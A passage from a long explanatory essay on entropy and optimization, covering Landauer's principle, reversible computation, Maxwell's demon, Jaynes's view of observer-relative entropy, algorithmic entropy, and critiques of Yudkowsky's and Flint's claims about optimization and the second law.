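Multiplying the optimization power by k_B T ln 2 doesn't even give a safe lower bound on the heat released. The baseline measure describes what would have happened without the optimizer, while Landauer's principle concerns the physical system's actual entropy at the start. If the ten coins from Step 1 are all known to start as tails, turning five to heads and tossing the rest has an average optimization power of 6.3 bits, but it raises the entropy of the row by 5 bits. An ideal device that randomized the last five coins could absorb up to 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat from its surroundings and turn it into work, instead of having to release heat.

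The heat can also exceed what you would calculate from optimization power. A blind procedure that always leaves random coins at rank 512 has only 1 bit of optimization power, but it erases 10 bits and must release at least 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

Searching for a good outcome produces heat in practice, but there is no known minimum per step of computation. *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (Bennett, 1973) showed how to run any computation reversibly. The machine records each step on a history tape, so it never loses information. When it finishes, it copies the answer onto a blank tape and then runs the computation backward, which clears the history step by step and leaves only the input and the answer. The history can be cleared this way because it follows from the input, whereas a tape of truly random data could only be erased irreversibly.

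Landauer came to the same view in his 1991 article *Information Is Physical*, writing that a computer has no unavoidable energy consumption per step. Yudkowsky likewise notes in his essay on engines of cognition that a reversible computer can compute logical truths while consuming arbitrarily little energy. A chess program could therefore in principle examine a billion positions, find a brilliant move and release almost no heat, if it had enough blank memory and time. The same applies to the search that produces a trained model, however many bits of improvement someone assigns to it.

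Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2019), in *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines*, worked out how the heat depends on the input and on the way a computer is built. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer.) In one of their designs, running a program releases, apart from a constant,

k_B T ln 2 × (length of the program − length of the shortest program with the same output)

A million-bit program whose output could have come from a 200,000-bit program therefore releases about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The shortest program for an output releases at most a fixed amount of heat, however unlikely random typing would be to produce that output. But when fed random bits, the same machine releases an infinite amount of heat on average, even though every run that finishes releases a finite amount.

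These are idealized machines, and in general no computer can find the shortest program for a given output. But they rule out any general formula for calculating the heat of producing a result from its improbability alone. The heat also depends on what the machine started with, how it was built and what it left in its memory.

### Whether the heat comes from measuring or from erasing

As explained in Step 3, a demon with a blank memory can in principle make an observation without doing work, although Yudkowsky claims otherwise in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*. He also calls the distinction between the work needed to measure and the work needed to erase "just a matter of words and perspective," though physicists have argued about it for most of a century.

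Leo Szilard in 1929 and Léon Brillouin in 1951 held that Maxwell's demon must create entropy when it measures. In Brillouin's example, the demon tries to see molecules inside a box at a uniform temperature. Thermal radiation there looks the same from every direction, so the molecules don't stand out, and the demon needs a lamp whose photons have more energy than the background. Brillouin calculated that using up these photons creates more entropy than the demon can remove by using what it sees.

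His calculation applies to a demon with a lamp, but there are other ways to measure. Charles Bennett argued in 1982 that a memory could record a molecule's position without any work by interacting with the molecule slowly and reversibly. As Jun and colleagues explain, the second law then requires work when the demon clears its memory, in agreement with Landauer's principle. Most physicists now accept this account, but some still disagree, as in *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025).

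Whether measurement or erasure must release heat depends on the memory. In the asymmetric memory described earlier, 0 has four times as many microstates as 1, so erasing a random bit by resetting the memory to 0 need not release heat. If the memory starts at 0 and copies a random bit from a target, the memory begins with 2 bits of internal entropy and the target with 1 bit, for a total of 3. Afterwards, the two share one random bit and the memory has 1 bit of internal entropy on average, for a total of 2. The measurement must therefore release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat. With a symmetric memory, the measurement need not release heat, but erasing the random bit must release at least k_B T ln 2.

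Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda proved in 2009 that measurement and erasure together require at least k_B T ln 2 of work per bit of mutual information gained, although either alone can require less work, or none.

Yudkowsky argues that a demon could violate the second law if measuring took no work, but the law holds as long as clearing the memory takes work. The minimum total work for a complete cycle is the same whether it is needed for measuring or for clearing. Still, a sensitive enough instrument could detect which step heats the surroundings, which depends on how the memory was built. The timing also matters for a device with plenty of blank memory, which can measure first and release the heat much later.

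### Norton's objections

The philosopher of physics John D. Norton has criticized Landauer's principle for more than two decades. In the late 1990s, he and John Earman presented its defenders with a dilemma. If we assume that a Maxwell's demon obeys the second law, we already know it will fail, and Landauer's principle adds nothing. If we don't assume this, we can't use the second law to derive the principle, which then needs some other justification.

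In *Eaters of the Lotus* (2005), Norton criticizes the usual derivation of Landauer's principle. A cell that holds a 0 and a cell that holds a 1 are each in one definite state, and in a symmetric memory they have the same thermodynamic entropy. The derivation gives a cell with random data an extra k_B ln 2 of entropy by treating the two possibilities as a single ensemble. This makes sense for a gas molecule, which moves through its whole container. But a bead that stores a bit behind a high barrier stays on its own side, so Norton considers the extra entropy illegitimate.

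Bennett replied to Earman and Norton in *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon* (2003). He concedes that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but maintains that it still helps explain why a particular demon fails. This seems right. Knowing that a perpetual motion machine can't work doesn't tell us which part will fail, and before Bennett many physicists looked for the demon's problem in its measurements.

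The later objection, about ensembles, can also be answered. A blind reset has to work for both starting positions. By Liouville's theorem, the microstates that begin on the left and those that begin on the right can't end up in the same region of phase space, so the surroundings need enough states to accommodate both. This is true even if the bead doesn't wander. Refusing to count the extra k_B ln 2 as entropy doesn't change the average heat over many resets, and Jun and colleagues measured the corresponding work.

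Norton's later objection, in *All Shook Up* (2013), is harder to dismiss. An infinitely slow process on a molecular scale is about as likely to run backward as forward, because thermal fluctuations push it both ways. Making it finish reliably requires creating entropy. Norton calculates that a 95 percent chance of completion requires at least k_B ln 20, about 3 k_B, more than four times the k_B ln 2 of Landauer's bound. The experiments don't refute this, because their measurements leave out the lasers and electronics that drive each erasure forward. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention that computers might avoid this problem if something like a heavy flywheel drove the machine, so that momentum carried it through many steps. If Norton is right, k_B T ln 2 per bit remains a valid lower limit, but no complete device could get close to it for a single erasure.

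## Step 5: Ask whether the entropy depends on what an observer knows

The first four steps treat uncertainty in bits and entropy in joules per kelvin as different quantities that match only under certain conditions. One could object that they are the same quantity, because both measure missing information. A shuffled deck has high entropy because nobody knows the order of the cards, and a glass of water has high entropy because someone who knows its temperature and pressure still knows almost nothing about its molecules. On this view, an agent that learns something reduces entropy in the same sense that a freezer does.

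Jaynes is the physicist most closely associated with the identity view. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a commentary on his early work, credits him with showing that the entropies of Boltzmann, Gibbs and Shannon follow from the same underlying logic. This doesn't make every Shannon entropy a thermodynamic entropy. Jaynes showed in 1965 that even Gibbs's formula gives the measured entropy only for the equilibrium distribution. He did think, however, that thermodynamic entropy depends on human choices.

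### Entropy and the choice of variables

In the 1965 paper, Jaynes calls entropy "anthropomorphic" and gives the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt. One experimenter works with its temperature and pressure, and finds entropy as a function of those two. Another works with its temperature, strain and electric polarization, and finds a different function. Jaynes considers it meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy before someone has chosen the variables.

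Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, shows that the choice has measurable consequences. When n moles of two different gases at the same temperature and pressure mix, the entropy rises by

ΔS = −nR [f ln f + (1 − f) ln(1 − f)]

where f is the fraction that belongs to the first gas and R is the gas constant, 8.31 joules per kelvin per mole. For half a mole of each, this is R ln 2, or 5.76 joules per kelvin. The formula doesn't depend on how much the gases differ, yet for two samples of the same gas the increase is zero.

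Jaynes then supposes that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which are identical except that A2 dissolves in "whifnium," an undiscovered element. Until whifnium is discovered, chemists rightly say that mixing two samples of argon leaves the entropy unchanged. Once they have it, they can build a piston that lets A2 through and stops A1. With half a mole of each kind at 300 kelvin, A1 pushes the piston as it expands into the whole volume and does about 864 joules of work. A second piston, made from another imaginary element that lets only A1 through, extracts another 864 joules from the expansion of A2. The total of about 1,730 joules equals T ΔS, so the entropy of mixing correctly predicts the available work.

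An observer who doesn't know about the two kinds sees argon with the same temperature, pressure and energy before and after, yet 1,730 joules of heat from the surroundings have turned entirely into work. This appears to violate the second law by 5.76 joules per kelvin. Jaynes concludes that the law forbids only a decrease that someone can reproduce by manipulating the chosen variables. An experimenter who seems to have found a violation should look for an unnoticed variable.

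We can't define the true entropy as the one that takes every variable into account. Jaynes notes that A2 could also turn out to be a mixture, and so on without end. If we did specify every atom, only one microstate would be left, and the entropy, k_B ln 1, would be zero for every crystal and every gas.

Chlorine isotopes are close to a real example of this. Natural chlorine is about 76 percent chlorine-35 and 24 percent chlorine-37, which gives an entropy of mixing of 4.6 joules per kelvin per mole of atoms. Standard chemical tables leave out this entropy, and chemists still get correct answers because ordinary reactions hardly separate isotopes, but an engineer separating the isotopes has to include it.

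In these examples, entropy depends on what an experimenter can measure and control, not on opinions. Someone who had only read about whifnium would get no work out of the argon, and Jaynes says the greater knowledge in his story comes from greater control. He adds that people who own the pistons but never use them can keep the old entropy and will still predict their experiments correctly. *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox* (2001) likewise holds that a system has many entropies, and that the resolution of the experiment determines whether to treat particles as distinguishable.

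### Is a fully known glass of water colder?

Yudkowsky goes further in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*. He imagines that you know only the temperature of a glass of water, 72 °F (22 °C), until "Saint Laplace" tells you the exact position and velocity of every atom. Yudkowsky says that, ignoring quantum mechanics, this knowledge makes the water colder, because you could take electricity out of it and leave behind an ice cube.

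Turning 250 grams of water at 22 °C into ice means removing about 106,000 joules of energy and 387 joules per kelvin of entropy. An agent with at least 4 × 10²⁵ bits of information about the molecules could in principle do this and extract all the energy as work. But having the information doesn't make the water colder. It doesn't change how the molecules exchange energy with a thermometer or an ice cube, so the thermometer would still read 22 °C and the ice cube would melt as fast as before.

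One can also compare how much work an ideal device could get from 250 grams of water in a room at 22 °C:

| Water | Thermometer reading | Maximum work |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid, only temperature and pressure known | 22 °C | 0 |
| Ice | 0 °C | about 7,600 J |
| Liquid, every molecule known | 22 °C | about 290,000 J |

Ice provides work because heat flows into it from the room. The known water provides work because the agent can predict how its molecules will push on things, so it is more like a flying bullet or a compressed spring than like ice. (The last figure is the water's entropy times the temperature, and some of the energy comes from the room.) Later in the essay, Yudkowsky writes that the demon uses the "coldness" of its mutual information to "make the actual water cold." This fits better than his answer does, since presumably the water wasn't cold before.

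The 4 × 10²⁵ bits would go out of date almost immediately, because the water keeps exchanging energy with the glass and the air. By Landauer's principle, erasing a complete record of the water in the same room would also release at least as much heat as the 290,000 joules of work gained.

The example also separates knowledge of the microstate from control over it. In 1965, Jaynes described the phase-space volume W of a macrostate as a measure of both our ignorance about the microstate and the experimenter's control over it. For an ordinary gas these are the same, since the experimenter knows only what the valves and thermostats have set. The person who hears from Saint Laplace knows the microstate exactly, but couldn't prepare a second glass in the same state.

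### The case for a fixed thermodynamic entropy

Opponents of the identity view hold that a substance's measurable macroscopic variables determine its thermodynamic entropy, while Shannon's formula is a broader mathematical concept that applies to any probability distribution. In practice, chemists treat entropy as a measurable property of the substance. Standard tables list about 70 joules per kelvin per mole for liquid water at room temperature, and two chemists who disagree on the number will repeat the calorimetry.

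Phil Attard defends this position in *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy*. He gives each state a weight determined by the physics, equal for all points of phase space in an isolated classical system, and defines entropy as k_B times the logarithm of the total weight. The weights determine the probabilities, so he considers it nonsensical to find probabilities by maximizing entropy, as Jaynes does. He also points out that information has no second law, since a message doesn't become more random as it goes on.

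The point about messages is correct and is a good reason not to apply the second law to arbitrary variables, but it isn't an argument against the identity view for a physical system in equilibrium.

Goldstein and colleagues, in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019), favor an "individualist" view, in which entropy is a property of an individual system. If someone learns the exact microstate of a gas, the Gibbs entropy of that person's distribution falls to zero, but the Boltzmann entropy doesn't change because the gas is still in the same macrostate. Brown and Mackey (2015) find it "curious, and disturbing" that every experiment measures a single system, yet Gibbs's imaginary collections of systems lead to a sensible equilibrium entropy.

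Wills, writing on the Gibbs paradox, proposes a criterion for when two thermodynamic systems are identical, based on the assumption of homogeneity. If the criterion works, we can decide whether mixing raises the entropy without referring to what anyone knows. But before the discovery of whifnium, no available test would have distinguished Jaynes's two kinds of argon.

Jaynes answers the charge of subjectivity with a comparison to fishing. The number of fish you catch is an objective fact, yet it depends on how much you know about fish. Similarly, the work you can extract from a system depends on what you know about its microstate. This is a good reply about extractable work, but the opponents want "entropy" to mean a property of the system that doesn't depend on what anyone knows, like the number of fish in the lake.

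Both camps have to choose macroscopic variables, and once they have chosen the same ones, they agree on the entropy of any system in equilibrium. They differ over whether to call it a fall in entropy when someone learns more than those variables specify. Grad (1961) blamed much of the confusion in the subject on the belief, "possibly theological in origin," that there is only one entropy. McGlynn (2025), however, recommends Jaynes's treatment for teaching because it deals with the paradox consistently and explains how entropy can increase even though the Gibbs entropy stays constant by Liouville's theorem.

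### Abstract entropy

Altair's *Introduction to abstract entropy* looks for what the various entropies have in common. It defines the entropy of a state as the number of bits needed to distinguish it from the other states in a given set. If we label the states with binary strings, starting with the shortest, the entropy of a state is the length of its label. Altair explains that low-entropy states are rare because there are few short strings. For example, only two strings have a length of 1, so at most two states can have an entropy of 1 bit.

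He says that such an entropy is subjective, because one can always swap the labels. For a Rubik's Cube, he gives the solved state the empty string and an entropy of zero, since people care about solving the cube. Someone who preferred a particular scrambled state could give it the empty string instead, without changing the cube. But relabeling can't reduce the average label length below a certain minimum. If the states have probabilities and no label may be the beginning of another, that minimum is the Shannon entropy, up to rounding.

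One commenter praised the unification but objected that Altair had called the wrong part of it entropy. In physics and information theory, the word refers to an average over a distribution, never to the −log p of a single state. Entropy averages −log p using the same probabilities p as weights, unlike the average number of apples, where the quantity being averaged exists independently of the probabilities. If the weights come from a different distribution, the result is a cross-entropy.

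Altair answered that he also wanted to include algorithmic entropy, which does apply to single states, and the reader agreed that this explained much of the dispute. Altair was open to another name for the single-state quantity. That would help, because if the quantity is called entropy, a person can "reduce entropy" by renaming the states of a cube.

### Algorithmic entropy

Algorithmic entropy removes most of the freedom to choose labels by using the shortest program that prints the description of a state. Ebtekar and Hutter, whose paper appeared in *Physical Review E* in 2025, build on a definition by Péter Gács. Divide phase space into cells, and let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that identifies cell x, and V(x) the cell's volume in some fixed unit. The algorithmic entropy is

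S(x) = K(x) + log₂ V(x)

The second term is the correction for size. With large cells, one for each macrostate, this term contains almost all the entropy. Specifying a hundred macroscopic quantities to twelve digits takes only about 4,000 bits, so S is practically the Boltzmann entropy. Almost all the entropy is in K when the cells are tiny and of equal volume. Halving the cells' width along every coordinate adds one bit per coordinate to the program for a typical state and reduces the correction by the same amount.

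For an ordinary glass of water, both methods give about 10²⁶ bits, because almost none of the microstates compatible with its temperature and pressure can be described much more briefly than by listing their coordinates. Edmonds (2026) uses the same relationship for teaching in *A Physical Framework for Algorithmic Entropy* and disclaims any "fundamental unification of physics and information."

The entropies can differ when a state has a pattern that the assumed distribution doesn't capture. For example, suppose a memory holds the first million binary digits of π. Someone who assumes the data is random would assign it a million bits of entropy, but its algorithmic entropy is tiny because a short program can print the digits. A machine that ran such a program could clear the memory reversibly and use the blank space to turn up to 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules of heat into work at 300 kelvin.

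Ebtekar and Hutter give another example, in which a robot flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Afterwards, the robot can do either a full charge's worth of work or none, and the algorithmic entropy of its actual state determines which. The Gibbs entropy of the mixture of both outcomes corresponds to about half a charge's worth. They show that Gibbs entropy is the average algorithmic entropy over a distribution, calculated as if the computer already had that distribution, so it gives the average capacity to do work for a known distribution, while algorithmic entropy gives the capacity of one particular state.

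The length of the shortest program depends on the computer, but the lengths for two computers differ by at most the length of a program that makes one simulate the other. Ebtekar and Hutter allow 12 gibibytes for this program, which they consider far more than any practical case needs. The resulting difference in entropy is still less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin, which is negligible compared with the 970 joules per kelvin in a glass of water. A deck of cards, however, has only a few hundred bits of entropy in total, so its algorithmic entropy is meaningful only for a specified computer. A computer could also have arbitrary data built in, which would give that data a very short program. Ebtekar and Hutter exclude this by requiring a microscopic control head, but say that the argument isn't rigorous yet.

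The algorithmic second law allows small decreases. Over a fixed time step, the average of 2^(S before − S after) stays below a constant, so with probability greater than 1 − δ, the entropy falls by no more than

log₂(1/δ) + a constant

Apart from the constant, the probability that entropy falls by more than 1,000 bits is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A thousand bits is only about 10⁻²⁰ joules per kelvin. The law requires the cells to follow a Markovian process, as in Step 3. In 1965, Jaynes rejected proofs of this general type, arguing that an increase produced by dividing phase space into cells reflects the choice of cells and has no physical significance. Ebtekar and Hutter's correction for volume answers part of this objection, but they still need cells with suitable dynamics.

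No program can compute K in general. Finding a short program for a state proves that its entropy is low, but nobody can prove that a particular state's entropy is above a certain threshold. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that any measure of entropy that obeys a second law must have this limit. If one could compute large lower bounds on some other measure, a short program could search for a state with a provably high value and write it into memory. The machine could run the program again to make a second copy, use that copy to clear the first, and run backward to clear the second. The measure would have dropped from a high value to almost zero without the machine releasing any heat, so it couldn't obey a second law. Algorithmic entropy avoids this problem because any state that a short program can find has low entropy from the start.

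In these terms, Saint Laplace doesn't change the water, which still has an algorithmic entropy of about 10²⁶ bits. The Gibbs entropy falls to zero if one puts all the probability on the true microstate, but specifying that distribution takes 10²⁶ bits. Ebtekar and Hutter criticize the Gibbs approach for treating such knowledge as given from outside, when it has to be stored in a brain or some other memory.

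Daniel C, drawing on his work with Ebtekar, uses this to explain why entropy seems subjective. Suppose a demon has a 1,000-bit memory containing 600 incompressible bits. It has room for 400 more, and a bystander's beliefs about the memory can't change that. But if the bystander learns what the 600 bits are, the bystander's brain holds a second copy, which the demon and bystander together could use to clear the demon's memory without releasing heat. The apparent effect of belief is mutual information between two physical objects, the memory and the brain. Yudkowsky similarly writes that knowledge has to be represented in a brain, which makes it as physical as anything else.

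### Does learning reduce entropy?

Learning reduces the Shannon entropy of a person's beliefs on average, though a single observation can raise it. Suppose a machine has a 10 percent chance of being faulty, and a test gives the right answer nine times in ten. The initial entropy is 0.47 bits. A negative result lowers it to about 0.1 bits, but after a positive result the chance of a fault is one half and the entropy is 1 bit. The average over both results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.26 bits, so the mutual information between the test result and the machine's condition is 0.21 bits.

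None of this lowers the thermodynamic entropy if macroscopic variables determine it. On that view, the machine is unchanged, and the person who ran the test has produced some heat. On the algorithmic view, learning about an object also leaves the object's entropy unchanged. The learner's memory gains entropy if it was blank before, and the mutual information can be used to extract work until something destroys the correlation between the memory and the object.

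The identity view comes closest to supporting the claim that learning reduces entropy, but only under two conditions. First, the variable has to be physical. A person who works out the billionth decimal digit of π goes from 3.3 bits of uncertainty to none, but Yudkowsky notes that knowledge of logical truths doesn't count in thermodynamics. Second, the observer's probability distribution has to reflect a real correlation with the system. Someone who becomes certain of the wrong order for a shuffled deck has beliefs with zero entropy but no information about the cards.

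If the person learns the right order, then on the identity view one can say that the deck has lost 226 bits of physical entropy relative to that person, although the far larger entropy of the cardboard is unchanged.

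## Step 6: Check which way entropy moves when the goal is reached

Suppose a porter is about to toss a coin to decide where a sealed container with 1 kilogram of ice at 0 °C will spend the week. In the shed, at 1 °C, the ice will melt. Outdoors, at −1 °C, it will stay frozen. Someone who wants the ice melted tells the porter to use the shed. Melting had a baseline probability of one half, so this person has exerted 1 bit of optimization power. The ice absorbs 334,000 joules as it melts, and its thermodynamic entropy rises by

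334,000 J / 273 K ≈ 1,220 J/K

or about 1.3 × 10²⁶ bits.

Now the container starts with liquid water at 0 °C. Another person wants ice and tells the porter to leave the container outdoors. This also counts as 1 bit of optimization power, but the water's entropy falls by 1,220 joules per kelvin.

Total entropy rises by about 4.5 joules per kelvin in both cases. The shed loses less entropy than the ice gains, because the shed gives up its heat at a slightly higher temperature than the ice receives it. Outdoors, the air gains more entropy than the freezing water loses. Someone who knew only the total couldn't tell which goal the porter had served.

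Changing the baseline also changes the optimization power without changing how much thermodynamic entropy the water loses. If the porter always left containers outdoors, the person who wanted ice would score 0 bits, but the water's entropy would still fall by 1,220 joules per kelvin.

Some goals can't be reached without a large rise in entropy. Burning a kilogram of dry wood to warm a room releases about 16 million joules, which adds roughly 50,000 joules per kelvin to the surroundings. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared optimizers to enzymes, which have a very improbable structure but speed up the reactions around them, often producing more entropy. Unlike an enzyme, which changes only how fast a reaction approaches equilibrium, a person can also decide whether to light the fire.

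### Four combinations

Both people in the porter example lower the Shannon entropy of the outcome (frozen or melted) from the 1 bit of the coin toss to zero. Reaching other goals raises it. A casino's shuffling machine takes a new deck in a known order and ideally makes all 52! orders equally likely, so the Shannon entropy of the order rises from 0 to 226 bits. Friction also warms the cards, and if a 100-gram deck warms by a tenth of a degree, its thermodynamic entropy rises by roughly 0.04 joules per kelvin, or 4 × 10²¹ bits.

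The remaining combination can arise when an experimenter wants to freeze one of two trays of water, each holding 1 kilogram at 0 °C, and tosses a coin to choose which, so that nobody can bias the choice. Without the experimenter, the water in both trays would certainly have stayed liquid. Now there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which tray freezes, but the total thermodynamic entropy of the water falls by 1,220 joules per kelvin however the coin lands.

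| | Thermodynamic entropy of the target falls | Thermodynamic entropy of the target rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Shannon entropy of the outcome falls** | Making sure that water freezes: −1 bit, −1,220 J/K | Making sure that ice melts: −1 bit, +1,220 J/K |
| **Shannon entropy of the outcome rises** | Tossing a coin to choose which tray to freeze: +1 bit, −1,220 J/K | Shuffling a new deck: +226 bits, +0.04 J/K |

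The table compares the Shannon entropy with what it would have been without the optimizer, and the thermodynamic entropy with its value at the start. The uncertainty about the trays adds one bit to the Gibbs entropy of the water, but this is less than one part in 10²⁶ of the fall in thermodynamic entropy.

### Wanting a random deck

Optimization power can't express what the casino wants. If all orders of the deck are equally good, every result scores −log₂ 1 = 0 bits, including the factory order. Ranking irregular orders above regular ones doesn't solve the problem, because a machine that always produced the same irregular order could score at least as well on average as a fair shuffler, and a player who memorized that order could ruin the casino.

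Replacing the ranking with a utility function doesn't help. The expected utility of a fair shuffle is the average utility of the 52! orders, so a machine that always deals the order with the highest utility does at least as well. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) proposes that it is desirable for a measure of optimization to be the average of a score for single outcomes. Any measure with this property has the same problem with the deck. Garrabrant's suggestion from Step 1 lacks this property, but it still compares distributions by expected utility, so it wouldn't credit the shuffler either.

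The casino wants a certain distribution, so one would have to rank distributions, for instance by their Shannon entropy. Alternatively, one can include the players' bets in the outcome and rank outcomes by the casino's takings. Randomness is then a means of increasing those takings, because even a player who knows exactly how the machine works can guess the top card only one time in 52.

### Entropy relative to a preference

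Yudkowsky's preference-relative entropy falls by definition whenever an outcome gets better according to the chosen ordering. He says that one could call the improbability of an equally good or better outcome the "negentropy" of the system relative to the ordering, meaning the amount by which its entropy falls short of the maximum. This is just the optimization power. He gives no separate formula for the entropy, and one commenter asked what he had in mind. For N equally likely outcomes, the natural choice is

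log₂ N − OP(x) = log₂ (number of outcomes at least as preferred as x)

In his draft, Altair likewise interprets optimization power as the negentropy of the macrostate "at least as good as x." He describes this as a way to formalize the idea that entropy and optimization are opposites.

Like Boltzmann's formula, this one takes the logarithm of a number of states, but it counts the outcomes that somebody would like at least as much as the current one, while Boltzmann's counts the microstates that share properties such as volume and temperature. When the ice melts, its preference-relative entropy falls from 1 bit to 0 for the person who wanted water and rises from 0 to 1 bit for the person who wanted ice. Its thermodynamic entropy rises by 1,220 joules per kelvin regardless of what either person wanted. So optimization is the opposite of entropy only if "entropy" already means entropy relative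 to the goal.

Another commenter raised a related question about Yudkowsky's switch, which a person forces to 1 to save the world while radiating a photon of waste heat. The commenter asked whether a different mind might see only the photon and conclude that a photon maximizer had accidentally hit a switch. The formula allows this conclusion because it accepts any ordering, but the photon's physical entropy is the same for both minds.

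### Does optimization need things nobody cares about?

Yudkowsky claims that if our preferences didn't divide the world into variables we care about and everything else, the second law "would prohibit us from ever doing optimization." His reasoning seems to be that any gain in one place would cause an equal or greater loss in another place that mattered just as much.

To test this, let the whole world, including the agent, have N microstates, and let somebody rank all of them from best to worst. The laws of physics are reversible, so in each time step every microstate moves to a different one. If all the microstates start out equally likely, each has a probability of 1/N. One step later, each microstate has received the probability of exactly one predecessor, which is again 1/N. With this uniform distribution as the baseline measure, the average optimization power at any time is

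(1/N) Σ log₂(N/k), for k from 1 to N, which equals log₂ N − (log₂ N!)/N

For large N, this is log₂ e, or about 1.44 bits. If the ranking contains ties, the average is lower, but it still doesn't change over time. No agent in this world can raise this average, however it ranks the microstates.

The same proof works for preferences that do divide the world, so it does not confirm Yudkowsky's claim, though it seems to. Suppose someone cares only about the switch, and it is at 1 in half of the microstates. Since all microstates stay equally likely, the probability that the switch is at 1 remains one half forever. Optimization is futile here because the world starts at maximum entropy, so even someone indifferent to waste heat cannot move entropy into the rest of the world.

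Now suppose that only M of the N microstates are possible at the start, all with equal probability. A reversible law moves them to M other microstates, and nothing in the second law prevents these from being the M best in the ranking. The average optimization power is then

log₂ N − (log₂ M!)/M ≈ log₂(N/M) + 1.44 bits

where the approximation holds for large M. The term log₂(N/M) is the amount by which the entropy at the start falls short of its maximum. If the number of possible microstates grows as a coarse-grained entropy rises, the highest achievable score falls by about one bit for every bit of entropy produced. But the score itself can still rise if it started below that limit.

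Suppose the ten coins from Step 1 are the whole world. The ranking by binary number covers every state and depends on every coin. If the coins all start as tails and the law of this world turns them all over, the score rises from 0 to 10 bits while the entropy stays at zero. The score and the entropy can also rise together, as they did in Step 1 when someone turned five coins and tossed the rest.

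Yudkowsky's argument is partly right, as we can see by imagining a person whose favorite outcome is the switch at 1 with no photon. At the start there is no photon and the position of the switch is unknown, so the chance of this outcome is already one half. A reversible process must take the two possible starting states to different states, so at most one of them can end in the favorite outcome, and the chance cannot rise above one half.

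But the person can still improve things with a process that leaves the switch alone if it is at 1, and otherwise flips it and emits a photon. This replaces a one-half chance that the world is destroyed with a one-half chance of an unwanted photon, which is better for anyone who minds the photon less than the end of the world. If they would rather lose the world than emit a photon, they should leave the switch alone, because the starting states are already the two best available.

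Yudkowsky also compares his claim to the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which no search method does better than another when averaged over all possible objectives. He adds that maximally disordered preferences in an ordered universe create much the same problem as orderly preferences in a disordered one. This is a better argument, but it isn't about the second law. For the ten coins, a ranking with no pattern takes about 8,770 bits to write down, so a person could store it and look up the best row. For a glass of water, which has an entropy of about 10²⁶ bits, the list would have to rank around 2 to the power of 10²⁶ microstates. No agent could store it or work out which actions would help, even with unlimited free energy.

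The actual universe is far from maximum entropy. The Sun's surface is at about 5,800 kelvin and the night sky at about 3 kelvin, and nearly everything people do depends on this difference. *Defining optimization*, an overview of the search for a formal definition, says that optimization is in a sense impossible in ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread out over all the available states. Averaged over a long enough time, such a system would also score 1.44 bits under any strict ranking. Yet physical laws are often ergodic and we regularly see optimization, so *Defining optimization* suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory. This fits the calculation above, where improvement is possible only until the entropy reaches its maximum.

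### Is the approach to equilibrium a kind of optimization?

If optimizers don't have to lower entropy, a system that merely drifts toward equilibrium might be an optimizer too. An ice cube in a warm room melts from almost any starting position, even if someone pushes it across the table. This resembles the definition of an optimizing system in *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020), introduced in Step 3. Under that definition, the system must move from a broad range of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, toward a small set of target configurations despite perturbations.

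Flint concludes that the universe as a whole is either not an optimizing system or "an extremely weak" one. By the second law it moves toward maximum entropy, so one could take the maximum-entropy configurations as the target and all configurations as the basin. But nearly all configurations are already at or close to maximum entropy, so the target fills almost the whole basin.

Flint's definition makes no exception for tendencies toward higher entropy, though one reader of the essay understood it that way. The universe fails the general requirement that the target be small compared with the basin. Daniel Filan had proposed the bottle cap as a difficult case for definitions of optimization. The cap keeps water molecules inside the bottle, but a capped bottle fails the same requirement because its target and basin are the same set. The cap also does nothing to bring back a molecule that gets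 out. A bottle cap can therefore hold entropy down without being an optimizer on Flint's account, since each gram of water it keeps from evaporating at 20 °C would have gained about 8 joules per kelvin of entropy.

A system that brings almost everything into a target set this large is excluded, even though one could call it a very successful optimizer, because a randomly chosen configuration of the universe would almost certainly be in the set already. Optimization power gives the same result, since an outcome shared by nearly the whole baseline scores close to 0 bits. The exclusion is principled in this respect, because it comes from a condition that applies to every system and has nothing to do with entropy as such.

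The size of a set depends on what we count. Flint's simplest example of an optimizing system is a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. If we count positions of the ball, the bottom is a small target. But the ball stops there only because friction turns its energy into heat. When a 1-kilogram ball comes to rest 1 meter lower down, it releases 9.8 joules, which at room temperature raises the entropy of the surroundings by 0.033 joules per kelvin, or 3.5 × 10²¹ bits. For the same total energy, the ball, valley and air together therefore have about 2 to the power of 3.5 × 10²¹ times as many microstates with the ball at the bottom as with the ball 1 meter higher. If we count microstates, the target fills almost the entire basin, and the ball fails to qualify as an optimizing system for the same reason as the universe.

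The reverse is also possible. A cup of coffee in a large room at 20 °C ends up at 20 °C whether it starts at 5 or 90 °C, and if someone reheats it, it cools down again. If we describe the coffee by its temperature in whole degrees from 0 to 99, it goes from 100 possible values to one, which counts as 6.6 bits of optimization under a uniform baseline. In terms of microstates, it is just approaching equilibrium. Flint counts positions for the ball and complete arrangements of matter for the universe. Both choices are reasonable, but they are why the two cases differ. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether a drift toward equilibrium is optimization until someone specifies the variables and how to measure the size of a set of configurations.

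A different problem arises over long enough periods. Flint imagines sealing an optimizing system, such as a team of house builders with their materials, in a closed chamber. The power supply eventually runs out and everything decays into a uniform gas, so strictly speaking, he says, there would be no optimizing systems at all. He doesn't consider this a serious challenge, since physicists routinely study steady states that won't last forever, but he offers two refinements. One can assume an outside source of power, or require only that the system move toward its target up to some time T. Both seem sensible, and the time limit agrees with the suggestion in *Defining optimization* that optimization may be temporary.

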